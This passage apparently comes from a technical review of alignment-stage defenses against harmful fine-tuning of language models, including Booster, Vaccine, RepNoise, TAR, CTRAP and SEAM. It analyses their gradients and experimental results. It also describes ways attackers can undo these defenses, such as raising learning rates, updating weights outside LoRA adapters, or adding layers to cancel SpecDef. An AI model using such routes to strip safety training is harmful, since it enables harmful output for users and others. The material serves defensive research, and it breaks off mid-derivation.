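A model that complies with harmful requests also has a small gradient on harmful data, so the defense works only if the model keeps harmful answers unlikely and still learns little from training on them.

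The chain rule shows what this requires. For one token, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_w \ell = J^{\top}(\pi - e_y)$$

Here π is the list of probabilities for all possible tokens, and e_y is a list of the same length with a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Their difference is the output error. J is a table of how sensitive each logit is to a change in each weight.

If the harmful token has probability p, the length of the output error is between 1 − p and about 1.4 times that. An unlikely token therefore has a large error, between about 1 and 1.4. For such a token, the gradient can be small only if the sensitivity is small, at least in the directions that would correct the error.

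Nguyen and colleagues use a related decomposition, in which the change in loss on one example after training on another is the product of the two output errors and a measure of how similarly the two outputs respond to changes in the weights. They apply it to benign training examples to argue that learning a user's task should have little effect on dissimilar harmful answers. The same algebra gives the requirement above when applied to harmful training examples.

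Suppose that a model chooses between a harmful token and a refusal, that one weight controls the difference between their logits, and that an attacker moves this weight by 0.1 in the harmful direction.

| Probability of the harmful token | Change in logit difference per unit of weight | Loss before the step | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.605 | 0.099 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 4.605 | 0.0099 |
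| 90% | 1 | 0.105 | 0.0096 |

The harmful loss drops about ten times as much for a model that refuses but has a sensitive output as for one that refuses and has an insensitive output. The drop is almost the same for the insensitive refuser and the model that complies 90% of the time, so the penalty barely distinguishes between them, and only the alignment loss makes the refuser preferable.

The harmful gradient of a batch can also be small because large gradients from different examples cancel when averaged, which offers less protection. Booster penalizes the average over a batch of ten harmful examples, and the gradients might not cancel in the same way for an attacker's different mixture. Booster draws new batches throughout alignment, which should make it hard for training to rely on cancellation, but only measuring each example's gradient separately can rule it out.

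The length of a gradient also depends on how the model's computation is divided among its weights. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network with the common ReLU activation, where a defender can divide one layer's weights by a positive number and multiply the next layer's by the same number. The outputs stay the same, but their sensitivity to each layer's weights changes. An attacker can notice the imbalance and reverse it with almost no effort.

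Booster penalizes the gradient only over the weights it trains, which in the standard experiments are the LoRA adapter's weights. An attacker who updates every weight, or adds a new adapter, moves the model in directions the penalty didn't cover. This could be one reason alignment-stage defenses have done poorly against full-parameter fine-tuning, though nobody has tested that explanation for Booster.

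### Measured gradients of harmful examples

Nguyen and colleagues provide the closest available measurements. Before fine-tuning, they computed each example's gradient length in one model aligned with their own method and another aligned with ordinary SFT. Harmful examples had clearly smaller gradients in the model aligned with their method than in the SFT model. In the model aligned with their method, harmful examples also had smaller gradients than benign examples, while in the SFT model their gradients remained large relative to benign ones.

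These are gradients of single examples, so cancellation between examples cannot explain the difference. The result matches the prediction from the analysis of the penalty, but it is only indirect evidence about Booster because Nguyen and colleagues did not measure a Booster model and their alignment method varies the weight of the penalty. They plot the distributions but give no averages, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

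Nguyen and colleagues call the harmful gradients negligible and drop them from their equation for a fine-tuning step, but their other results do not support going that far. With the flatness penalty as the only change from the SFT baseline, an attack with 20% harmful data on GSM8K still produced a harmful score of 13.0, compared with 23.9 for the baseline. If the harmful gradients had been negligible, the attack should have had almost no effect. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates, so they add a second defense during fine-tuning.

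### Whether a small gradient slows an attacker

If alignment divided the harmful loss by ten at every point near the current weights, the harmful gradient and curvature would also become ten times smaller. An attacker training only on harmful data could then multiply the learning rate by ten and follow the same path as before in the same number of steps. AdamW makes much of this adjustment automatically.

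Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, raise this objection to flattening in general. Strong curvature makes large steps unstable, so standard optimization results tie the number of training steps to the strongest curvature of the loss. For the best possible gradient method on a bowl-shaped loss, the guaranteed number of steps grows with the square root of that curvature. Rosati and colleagues conclude that simply reducing curvature is unlikely to work, since it permits a higher learning rate, though they allow that a more selective reduction might give some resistance.

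Their experiments show that the learning rate can matter a lot. They took models with defenses meant to suppress dangerous biological knowledge and trained them to answer questions about it again. The model defended with TAR reached only 31% accuracy after 510 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, but it passed 60% in about 66 steps at ten times that rate.

Rosati and colleagues therefore increase the curvature instead. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges the strongest responses of a few weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. An ordinary training step is then far too large and breaks the model. Without this defense, Llama-3.1-8B took 40 to 293 steps of harmful fine-tuning to pass a harmfulness score of 60%, depending on the learning rate. With the responses enlarged a millionfold, every run broke down by about the tenth step. But SpecDef also blocks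 benign fine-tuning, and an attacker who understands it can undo it by adding more layers. This required making a 360-million-parameter model roughly four to ten times larger.

Another theory concerns the condition number κ, the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes linear models in which an attacker trains a new output layer on top of fixed features. The standard guarantee is that each step multiplies the squared distance to the attacker's goal by at most 1 − 1/κ. This guarantees that the squared distance halves within 7 steps at κ = 10, but only within 693 steps at κ = 1,000. Dividing the whole loss by ten leaves κ unchanged, so a higher learning rate cannot remove this obstacle.

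Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if the condition number is much larger than on the raw input for the harmful task, no larger than on the raw input for the benign task, and the model still performs the benign task well. They point out that when the harmful and benign data vary along the same directions in the same order of importance, no choice of features can both maximize the condition number for the harmful task and minimize it for the benign one. Their analysis covers only linear models, but a similar conflict could arise in language models because harmful and benign answers in English share most of their grammar and vocabulary. Booster's penalty does not control the condition number, since it can make the harmful gradient small without changing the ratio of curvatures.

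These theories mostly describe an attacker who trains on one kind of data. In the standard attack, 90% of the examples belong to a legitimate task, which makes a small harmful gradient more protective. Raising the learning rate also enlarges the benign part of each update, so an attacker who wants good task performance can only raise it so far. The protection therefore depends on the size of harmful gradients relative to benign ones, a comparison that favored the model from Nguyen and colleagues. An attacker can weaken this protection by using more harmful data, or escape it altogether by giving up on the legitimate task.

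Sakamoto and colleagues make a more basic objection to training a model to resist training. The defender must find resistant weights by gradient descent, and the attacker can use the same gradients to leave them. In a test on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, they used gradient descent to try to move the weights far from their starting point, or to a region of high curvature, without changing the network's outputs. This failed at every setting they tried, even though rescaling the layers shows that such weights exist.

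That experiment provides little direct evidence about Booster, which looks for a small slope on harmful data rather than high curvature and does not need to preserve the original model's outputs. The fine-tuning curves show that Booster's search at least partly succeeds. Sakamoto and colleagues' measure of an attack is more useful here, because it includes the effort of searching for a good learning rate or batch size. By that measure, a small harmful gradient can still help a defender even when a higher learning rate would overcome it, since the attacker must first use some training runs to find one that works.

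## How it differs from perturbing the model's embeddings

Booster simulates an attack by changing the model's weights. An older group of defenses works instead on the hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers often call these embeddings. The first such defense, Vaccine, appeared about seven months before Booster and inspired its name.

### Vaccine

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) first measured how far the outputs of a model's attention layers moved during fine-tuning, by running the same alignment examples through the model before and after. Both this distance and the harmful score grew with the harmful share of the fine-tuning data. They called the movement harmful embedding drift and conjectured that it breaks the model's refusals because the shifted activations no longer carry the right information about the request.

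Drift follows directly from a change in the weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning adds ΔW to that matrix, the new output is

$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

The second term is a shift added to the old output. Vaccine trains the model to tolerate such shifts, whichever weights produce them. Its objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ f(w,\epsilon)$$

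where f(w, ε) is the alignment loss when the software adds a shift ε to the layers' outputs, and ρ is the greatest length that the shifts in all layers may have together. The inner maximum finds the shift that does most damage to the safe answers. The outer minimum finds weights that give the safe answers anyway.

Finding the worst shift exactly would be expensive, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight line near the current activations. The worst direction is then the gradient, and the shift for layer l is

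$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} f}{\lVert\nabla_{e} f\rVert}$$

Here e_l denotes the activations of layer l, and the denominator is the norm of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. A layer gets a larger share of the shift if the loss is more sensitive to its activations.

One training step goes as follows.

1. The software runs a batch from the alignment dataset through the model and computes the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to every layer's activations.
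2. It scales these gradients to a total length of ρ, which gives the shift.
3. It runs the same batch again, adding each layer's shift to that layer's output.
4. It computes the gradient of the resulting loss with respect to the weights, updates the weights and discards the shift.

Harmful answers play no part in this. The defender needs only harmful requests with safe answers.

The direction of the shift matters. With ρ = 2, Vaccine had a harmful score of 49.0 and an SST-2 accuracy of 93.6%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the computed shift with a moderate amount of random noise, the harmful score was 56.0 and accuracy fell to 73.8%. Much stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but it also lowered accuracy to 46.6%, about chance for a task with two labels, so the harmful score may be low simply because the model no longer worked.

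Larger computed shifts gave more protection but reduced accuracy on the user's task. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. As intended, the activations of a Vaccine model drifted less during the attack than those of an SFT model.

This account does not easily explain one further result. A variant of Vaccine that uses less compute calculates the shift only once every fixed number of steps, and its pseudocode shows ordinary training in between. Alignment took about 20,000 steps, so calculating the shift every 10,000 steps should perturb only two of them. The harmful score was still 53.2, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for SFT. Two perturbed steps could hardly make a model robust, so either the software kept applying an old shift between calculations, or chance accounts for part of the gap with SFT. With 500 test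 requests, each score has a sampling error of about two points.

### Perturbing selected layers

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether every layer needs to be perturbed. They started with the first few of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers and gradually included more. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, with about 20 layers perturbed, and rose to 23.75 with all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful data, which suggested using gradient size to choose layers instead of trying every combination.

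Their method, T-Vaccine, measures the length s_l of the harmful-loss gradient at each layer's activations and draws layers at random with probability

$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_{k} s_k}$$

It recomputes these probabilities at regular intervals. At each training step, it samples eight layers, applies Vaccine's shift to them, updates their weights and freezes the rest. Because the software stores no gradients or optimizer data for frozen layers, peak memory falls from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, low enough to fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card.

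Unlike Vaccine, T-Vaccine therefore needs some harmful data, but it needs only 200 examples and uses them only to choose layers, not to train the model. In the default attack, its harmful score was 14.97, compared with 23.75 for Vaccine and 30.94 for SFT.

Comparing T-Vaccine with Vaccine doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing fewer layers, because T-Vaccine also trains fewer layers at each step and shifts each chosen layer more. The shift per layer is larger because the total length stays at ρ but is shared by fewer than all 32 layers. The earlier experiment with the first 20 layers is better evidence that perturbing the last layers does harm, although choosing the best number of layers by test score makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

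### RepNoise

Vaccine prepares the model for a temporary shift, while RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), permanently changes the activations that harmful text produces. RepNoise assumes that ordinary safety training leaves the model's internal representation of harmful material intact and only teaches the model to bypass it, so an attacker can quickly recover it. It therefore tries to turn that representation into random noise.

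In the notation used for Booster, its loss is

$$f(w) + a\,N(w) - b\,h(w)$$

where a and b set the strengths of the last two terms. The first term teaches safe answers. N(w) measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise, and lowering it makes them more like noise. The last term rewards a high harmful loss.

To compute N(w), the software measures the distance between each layer's activations on harmful text and fresh random draws, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of samples. The training data pairs each harmful request with a compliant answer and a safe one. The software ignores tokens that appear in both request-answer pairs, so it scrambles the activations for the compliant answer but not for the request.

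RepNoise's reward for high harmful loss resembles the term that made training collapse in early versions of Booster, but in practice RepNoise uses the logarithm of the loss, which weakens the reward's effect as the loss grows. The noise term seems to provide most of the protection. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 10,000 purely harmful examples at their lowest learning rate and used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.74, a model trained with RepNoise minus the noise term 0.70, and one trained with full RepNoise 0.12.

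In that test, the defender had trained on the same examples the attacker used. Withholding whole categories of harm from the defender made little difference, with scores of 0.14 or below in attacks using 1,000 examples. But those categories came from the same BeaverTails collection, and switching to another set of harmful questions could break the defense.

RepNoise and T-Vaccine found that the same layers matter. Freezing layers 20 to 31 while training RepNoise hardly weakened the defense, whereas freezing the first ten or so removed it entirely. Against 10,000 examples, however, freezing the last layer alone weakened the defense more than freezing layers 20 to 31, which include it (scores of 0.67 and 0.13). This suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

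The theory behind RepNoise seems to contradict Booster. Rosati and colleagues estimate the probability that training will move a model from its current weights to harmful ones in a given time. In their simplified formula, larger harmful gradients make this less likely, while Booster tries to make the same gradients small. In plain gradient descent, though, a larger gradient produces a larger step and reduces the loss faster. The simplified formula omits the randomness of training and a term describing how the gradient changes along the path, which they acknowledge could matter a lot. Since RepNoise's noise term accounts for most of the measured benefit, the method's success is little evidence that large harmful gradients protect a model.

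### The methods side by side

| Method | What it changes | Direction | Data | What it tries to keep stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Activations in every layer, temporarily | Raises alignment loss fastest | Alignment dataset | Safe answers, despite the shift |
| T-Vaccine | Activations in eight sampled layers, temporarily | Raises alignment loss fastest | Alignment dataset, plus 200 harmful examples to choose layers | Safe answers, despite the shift |
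| RepNoise | Activations on harmful text, permanently | Toward random noise | Harmful requests with both kinds of answer | Safe answers, while harmful representations break down |
| Booster | Weights, temporarily | Lowers harmful loss fastest | Alignment and harmful datasets | Harmful loss, over the simulated step |

Vaccine and Booster are more alike than the table suggests. Putting Vaccine's worst shift back into the straight-line approximation gives an objective of about

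$$f(w) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla_{e} f(w)\rVert$$

For a short step, Booster's penalty is λα‖g‖, which has the same form as Vaccine's. Both methods add the length of a gradient to the alignment loss, but Vaccine uses the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the activations, while Booster uses the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the weights. Because ρ is a length in activation space and α is a length in weight space, values such as a ρ of 5 and an α of 0.1 can't be compared directly.

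Vaccine flattens the same loss that it minimizes, so it avoids the conflict in Booster between the alignment loss and the penalty. But its objective doesn't limit how fast the harmful loss can fall, so its protection has to come from keeping refusals likely. This should help at the first token of an answer, because a compliant opening can gain probability only if other openings lose it. If the model does begin to comply, nothing in Vaccine specifically makes the rest of the harmful answer hard to learn. Booster's penalty covers every token of the harmful answers, though only as an average.

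The two methods also rest on different assumptions about the attack. Vaccine trains the model to resist the shift in its activations that would hurt refusals most. An attacker's data may shift them differently, in which case some of that training goes into resisting shifts that no attack would cause. Huang and colleagues argue in the Booster paper that the alignment dataset alone may not be enough to counter an attack for which harmful examples are available. Booster more directly targets what an attacker would do, but unlike Vaccine, it depends on the defender's harmful examples resembling the attacker's.

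Perturbing activations may also have an advantage because a shift in activations can represent a change in any weights that feed into them, whereas Booster's penalty covers only the weights the defender trains. The Vaccine experiments offer modest support for this. Vaccine's harmful score was 6.8 points below SFT's when the attack on SST-2 trained a new adapter, and 3.0 points below when the attack continued training the alignment adapter. Both attacks used LoRA, so they don't show how well Vaccine would work if the attacker updated every weight.

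Perturbing activations, as Vaccine does, may reduce general ability more than penalizing harmful-loss reduction, as Booster does. Before any fine-tuning, a Gemma-2-9B model aligned with SFT answered 13.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems correctly, compared with 13.4% for Booster, 12.8% for RepNoise and 9.5% for Vaccine. With a test of about 1,000 problems, sampling error alone could explain the drops in accuracy from SFT to Booster and RepNoise, but not the drop to Vaccine.

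### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine changes how the model computes the alignment loss, and Booster adds a separate term for the harmful loss, so a developer can combine them by replacing f(w) in Booster's objective with Vaccine's worst-case loss. The penalty does not depend on the shift ε, so the worst shift is the same as in Vaccine alone. Each training step needs two gradients on safe answers and two on harmful ones.

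In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues tested this combination on models trained with 500 alignment examples instead of the usual 5,000. They fine-tuned each model on SST-2 datasets of five sizes.

| User examples, n | Harmful score, Vaccine | Harmful score, Booster | Harmful score, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.7 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 60.2 | 26.6 | 23.8 |
| 1,500 | 72.2 | 47.5 | 44.4 |
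| 2,000 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| 2,500 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 68.7 |
| Average | 62.12 | 45.08 | 41.20 |

The combination had the lowest harmful score at every size, averaging 3.88 points below Booster alone. Its average fine-tuning accuracy was 93.39%, 0.74 points below Booster's. The difference in harmful score is large compared with sampling error only at n = 500. At the other four sizes it is between 2.8 and 4.2 points, with a sampling error of about two points. If each method's five attacks started from the same aligned model, as is usual, one lucky alignment run could explain the combination's lead at all five sizes.

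The amount of alignment data mattered more than whether Booster was combined with Vaccine. At n = 1,000, Booster alone scored 26.6 with 500 alignment examples and 8.3 with the usual 5,000. Huang and colleagues report results for the combination only with the smaller dataset. Vaccine may make up for the shortage of examples there by training on altered versions of them, so it could add less when examples are plentiful.

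Li and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the methods complement each other because they perturb different spaces. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but they would also be consistent with both methods strengthening the same kind of resistance, with neither having reached its limit. A fairer test would compare the combination with Booster alone, using a higher λ for Booster and the same amount of computation for both.

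### The VaccineBooster study

Akram and colleagues tested whether the two perturbations protect different things. They compared VaccineBooster, their method that combines the two, with versions that used only one. They aligned Llama-2-7B for three epochs, then fine-tuned it for one epoch on 500 harmful examples with no legitimate task mixed in. Afterward, they asked each model ten harmful questions.

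They measured refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. They also sent each answer to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm, and took each answer's highest score, then averaged these across answers. All the models had refused all ten questions before the attack.

| Alignment method | Moderation score (lower is safer) | Refusals retained |
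|---|---|---|
| Vaccine component only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster component only | 0.401 | 50% |
| Both | 0.315 | 20% |
| Both, second run | 0.329 | 40% |

Based on the first three rows, Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing activations mainly makes the content of answers less harmful, while penalizing the harmful-loss drop mainly preserves explicit refusals. They present this as an observed pattern, not an established effect.

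The refusal figures can't support the claim that one method is better than the other. The 50% and 20% rates are five and two refusals out of ten, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 35% of the time if the methods were equally good. When the 20% run was repeated with identical settings, the model retained four refusals instead of two. Akram and colleagues didn't fix a random seed for training or for sampling answers, so each figure is a single random draw.

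The moderation scores agreed better between the two runs, but they don't fit the proposed division either. If perturbing activations made content safer, the Vaccine component alone should have beaten the Booster component alone, but it did slightly worse. Raising the Vaccine component's strength, ρ, from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, and raising the Booster component's strength, λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered it from 0.362 to 0.283. Strengthening the Booster component thus affected the content of the answers, which was supposed to be Vaccine's role, and had no clear effect on refusals, which stayed between 30% and 40%.

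A lower moderation score may not mean a safer model. In Vaccine's tests, strong random noise made a model look harmless by ruining it, and Akram and colleagues did not measure whether their models were still useful. Their shifts were also larger than ρ suggests, because they gave each layer its own shift of length ρ, whereas Vaccine divides one shift of that length among all the layers. With their method, ρ = 2 over 32 layers gives a total length of about 11.

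The larger problem is that the study barely tested Booster, because it set λ to 0.001 instead of the default 5. At one five-thousandth of its normal weight, the penalty may have had almost no effect, which would make the "Booster-only" model close to an ordinary SFT model. Its 50% refusal rate could then be roughly what an undefended model would retain after this attack. Akram and colleagues did not include an undefended model, so their results cannot rule this out.

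Vaccine and Booster have different training objectives, but the evidence does not yet show that they protect against different kinds of damage. The Booster paper's experiment gives some reason to think that using both helps when alignment data is scarce. However, it does not measure content and refusals separately, and the VaccineBooster results are too noisy to make up for that. A more direct test would attack a Vaccine model and a Booster model with the same data, then measure how far each model's activations drift on safe answers and how much its harmful loss falls. If Vaccine reduced only the drift and Booster only the fall in loss, that would be good reason to treat them as separate protections.

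## Other training objectives that simulate a harmful step

Booster is one of several defenses that move the weights along a harmful gradient during alignment. The others measure something different at the point they reach. Most of them minimize

$$f(w) + \lambda\,R(w')$$

where w′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack and R is a loss that is low when the moved model behaves as the defender intends. In Booster, that part of the objective is the drop h(w) − h(w′).

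*A Few Steps Further* (2026) calls these look-ahead defenses and divides them by how the defender wants the model to behave after the simulated harmful step. In an anchoring defense, such as Booster, the model should still refuse, or at least have made little progress toward harmful answers. In a self-destruction defense, the model should lose its general ability, so that an attacker who removes the refusals is left with a model that is not worth using.

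### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, which was used mainly to stop a model from answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but also to protect refusals. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and simulates a long attack at each training step.

1. The software fine-tunes the current weights w on harmful data for K = 64 steps, passing through the points w′₁ to w′₆₄.
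2. At intervals along this path, such as every fourth step, it computes the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss. It uses the same held-out batch each time.
3. It averages these gradients and adds the gradient of a retain loss, which protects the model's general ability.
4. It goes back to w and applies the combined update there.

For weapons knowledge, the objective is

$$q(w) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E(w'_k)$$

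where q(w) is the retain loss and E is the entropy of the model's predictions on the restricted text. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens.

Like Booster, TAR applies a gradient from the moved weights directly to the original ones. If the simulated attack uses plain gradient steps with learning rate η′, the exact gradient after k steps is

$$(I-\eta' H_0)(I-\eta' H_1)\cdots(I-\eta' H_{k-1})\,\nabla E(w'_k)$$

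where H_j is the Hessian of the harmful loss after j steps. TAR replaces the whole product with the identity matrix. Each step adds another factor to what this leaves out, so the approximation is probably much rougher after 64 steps than after Booster's single short one.

### Why TAR uses entropy

An early version of Booster had a similar structure but rewarded a high cross-entropy loss on harmful answers. Huang and colleagues abandoned it after it left the model repeating one word. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that maximizing cross-entropy can make training diverge. Even when they capped the loss, training raised it only at the start of the simulated attack. The loss stayed low at later steps, so the defense would have delayed a real attacker very little.

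Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the maximum is log V, or about 11.8 for Llama-3's roughly 128,000 tokens. Every token then has probability 1/V, so the cross-entropy loss on any answer is also log V. Making a harmful answer even less likely would require uneven predictions, which would lower the entropy. The reward therefore pushes the harmful loss up toward log V but not beyond it.

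The retain loss also guards against collapse. It includes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on general text, plus the squared distance between the model's hidden activations on that text and the activations it had before this phase of training. Both terms would be high for a model that repeated one word. Booster's alignment loss is computed only on safe answers to harmful requests, so it protects general ability less directly.

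High entropy produces noise instead of a refusal, so TAR needs a different loss to protect refusals. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request. With a safe answer y_s and a harmful answer y_h, the loss at the moved weights is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{w'}(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{w'}(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

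where π₀ is a fixed reference model, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the model favors the safe answer more strongly than the reference model does. It approaches zero as that preference grows, so the optimizer gains less and less from making the harmful answer even more unlikely.

### What TAR achieved

TAR worked well for weapons knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on a Llama-3-8B model trained to withhold biological weapons knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, the attacked model averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model. Raising entropy without simulating an attack gave 65.8%, and TAR's initial safeguard alone gave 61.6%, so most of the protection came from the simulated attacks. However, TAR also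 lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack.

TAR's results were weaker for refusals, which are closer to Booster's task. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues note that the DPO loss does not necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat. But they also trained the refusal version for only 100 steps instead of 750, so the choice of loss may not be the only reason for the weaker results.

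Two experiments with TAR bear on Booster's use of a single harmful step. When the researchers varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations kept the harmful loss high for longer in a real attack of 1,000 steps. An early version of TAR did poorly against an attacker who trained first on harmless text and then on biological weapons material, with accuracy recovering to 58.7%. After the researchers added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulation, accuracy recovered to only 29.7% in attacks of 500 steps. A defender may therefore need to anticipate the order of the attacker's data as well as its content. Booster simulates training only on harmful data, so its simulation does not cover attacks that start with harmless text.

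As an unintended side effect of TAR, the model usually lost general ability when an attack failed to recover the restricted knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as a problem for the attacker, but they warn that a legitimate user whose data includes some restricted material could also end up with a poor model.

### CTRAP

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that removing selected harmful knowledge cannot work for long, because a capable model can learn it again. In their test on Llama-2-7B, models defended with RepNoise or another knowledge-removal method started with a higher harmful loss than an undefended model, but the difference had almost disappeared after about 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning. CTRAP is therefore designed to make a model lose the general ability it would need for relearning, but only if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

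The objective is

$$f(w) + \lambda\,c\big(w-\alpha\nabla h(w)\big)$$

where c is the collapse loss, the cross-entropy loss for predicting one fixed token at every position in ordinary dialogue. If the token is "error", a model with a low collapse loss outputs "error error error" whatever the request. The alignment loss f includes 5,000 ordinary helpful answers as well as refusals, so the unmoved model has to keep working normally. Both λ and α are 0.1. Unlike Booster, CTRAP does not normalize the simulated step, so the step is longer when the harmful gradient is larger.

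A first-order approximation shows how the trap works:

$$c(w-\alpha\nabla h) \approx c(w) - \alpha\,\nabla h\cdot\nabla c$$

Training could reduce this by lowering c(w), but the helpful answers in f prevent that, because a model with low c(w) is already broken. Training can instead make the harmful gradient and the collapse gradient point in similar directions, so that a step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes "error" more likely in ordinary conversation.

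### Why benign fine-tuning should not trigger the trap

A training step on a customer's benign data, with gradient ∇b and learning rate η, changes the collapse loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla b\cdot\nabla c$$

The trap stays inactive as long as ∇b and ∇c do not point in similar directions. There is some reason to expect that they won't, because training on a correct label or a worked mathematics solution makes those tokens more likely and, since probabilities sum to one, usually makes "error" less likely.

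But harmful answers also consist mostly of ordinary words, so the same effect works against the trap during an attack. CTRAP must rely on whatever distinguishes harmful gradients from benign ones, yet its objective simulates only a harmful step. A customer who fine-tunes on crime fiction or computer-security reports might come closer to triggering the trap than one who fine-tunes on labeled movie reviews.

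In the tests by Yi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary tasks did not seem to trigger CTRAP's collapse. Averaged over three models, CTRAP's accuracy after clean fine-tuning was 93.7% on SST-2, 84.9% on AGNEWS and 40.7% on GSM8K, compared with 93.0%, 85.6% and 40.7% for the SFT baseline. The collapse loss also stayed level during benign fine-tuning.

The CTRAP paper's plot of harmful fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The paper describes the collapse loss as rising and treats this as a sign that the trap was triggered, but by its own definition a collapsed model has a low collapse loss. The model's answers are clearer evidence of collapse. When asked about curse words after harmful fine-tuning, the CTRAP model began a normal sentence and then repeated "error".

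CTRAP had its largest advantage over Booster when the attacker used only harmful data. After training on 500 harmful examples, a Gemma-2-9B model had a harmful score of 11.3 with CTRAP, 66.9 with Booster and 65.5 with SFT. When the attacker mixed harmful examples into SST-2, the difference depended on the model. With 25% harmful data, Gemma-2-9B scored 3.3 with CTRAP and 19.4 with Booster. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.6 with CTRAP and 3.1 with Booster across five harmful fractions.

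These scores count gibberish as safe, so they do not measure how often the CTRAP model still refused. A high harmfulness score can also overstate how useful a model is to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B without limiting how much general ability it lost, and its answers still looked harmful even though its accuracy on a broad knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. Judging a self-destructive model therefore requires measuring what an attacker can still do with it.

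Self-destruction is also worse than anchoring for customers who overlook a few harmful examples in a legitimate dataset. An anchored model may still learn the task, while a model that collapses is useless. CTRAP's main accuracy figures come from clean datasets, so they do not measure how much harmful data a dataset can contain before the model collapses.

### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build a similar trap by comparing gradient directions. Their method, SEAM, penalizes the cosine similarity between the harmful gradient and the gradient of b(w), the loss on ordinary instructions with helpful answers:

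$$\cos(\nabla h,\nabla b) = \frac{\nabla h\cdot\nabla b}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert\,\lVert\nabla b\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It also predicts what a simulated harmful step of length α would do to the benign loss:

$$b(w-\alpha u) \approx b(w) - \alpha\,\lVert\nabla b\rVert\cos(\nabla h,\nabla b)$$

When the cosine is negative, learning harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary ones. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and rewards a high harmful loss, so that an attack takes more steps and does more damage to the model. Like RepNoise, it uses the logarithm of the harmful loss in this reward.

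The exact gradient of the cosine contains second derivatives. Like Booster, SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients before and after moving the weights a small distance. This distance is about 0.001, a hundredth of Booster's. Wang and colleagues prove that the main part of the estimation error shrinks in proportion to the distance.

When the gradients oppose each other, a training step on benign data should also raise the harmful loss, just as a harmful step raises the benign loss. Huang and colleagues suggested this offsetting effect but did not pursue it. SEAM uses 4,000 general instructions from Alpaca to represent customers' data, so the effect will carry over to a customer's task only if the task's gradient is similar to that of the Alpaca data.

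The benign examples in a mixed attack could also repair some of the damage to the model's general ability. Self-destruction may therefore occur only when most of the attack data is harmful, although the benign examples would also slow the loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues report that models showed little harmful behavior after mild attacks and that their general performance collapsed after strong ones.

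### Antibody's adaptive penalty

Antibody has the same penalty as Booster but changes its weight at every training step. Nguyen and colleagues derive this weight from their definition of sharpness, the largest drop in harmful loss within a small distance of the current weights. Let S(w) be the sharpness. At each step, they look for the update direction δ that is closest to the alignment gradient while still reducing sharpness by a required amount:

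$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla f-\delta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla S\cdot\delta \ge a_t$$

If the alignment gradient already reduces sharpness enough, it needs no correction. Otherwise, the shortest correction lies along ∇S, because moving in any perpendicular direction would take δ further from ∇f without reducing sharpness. The solution is

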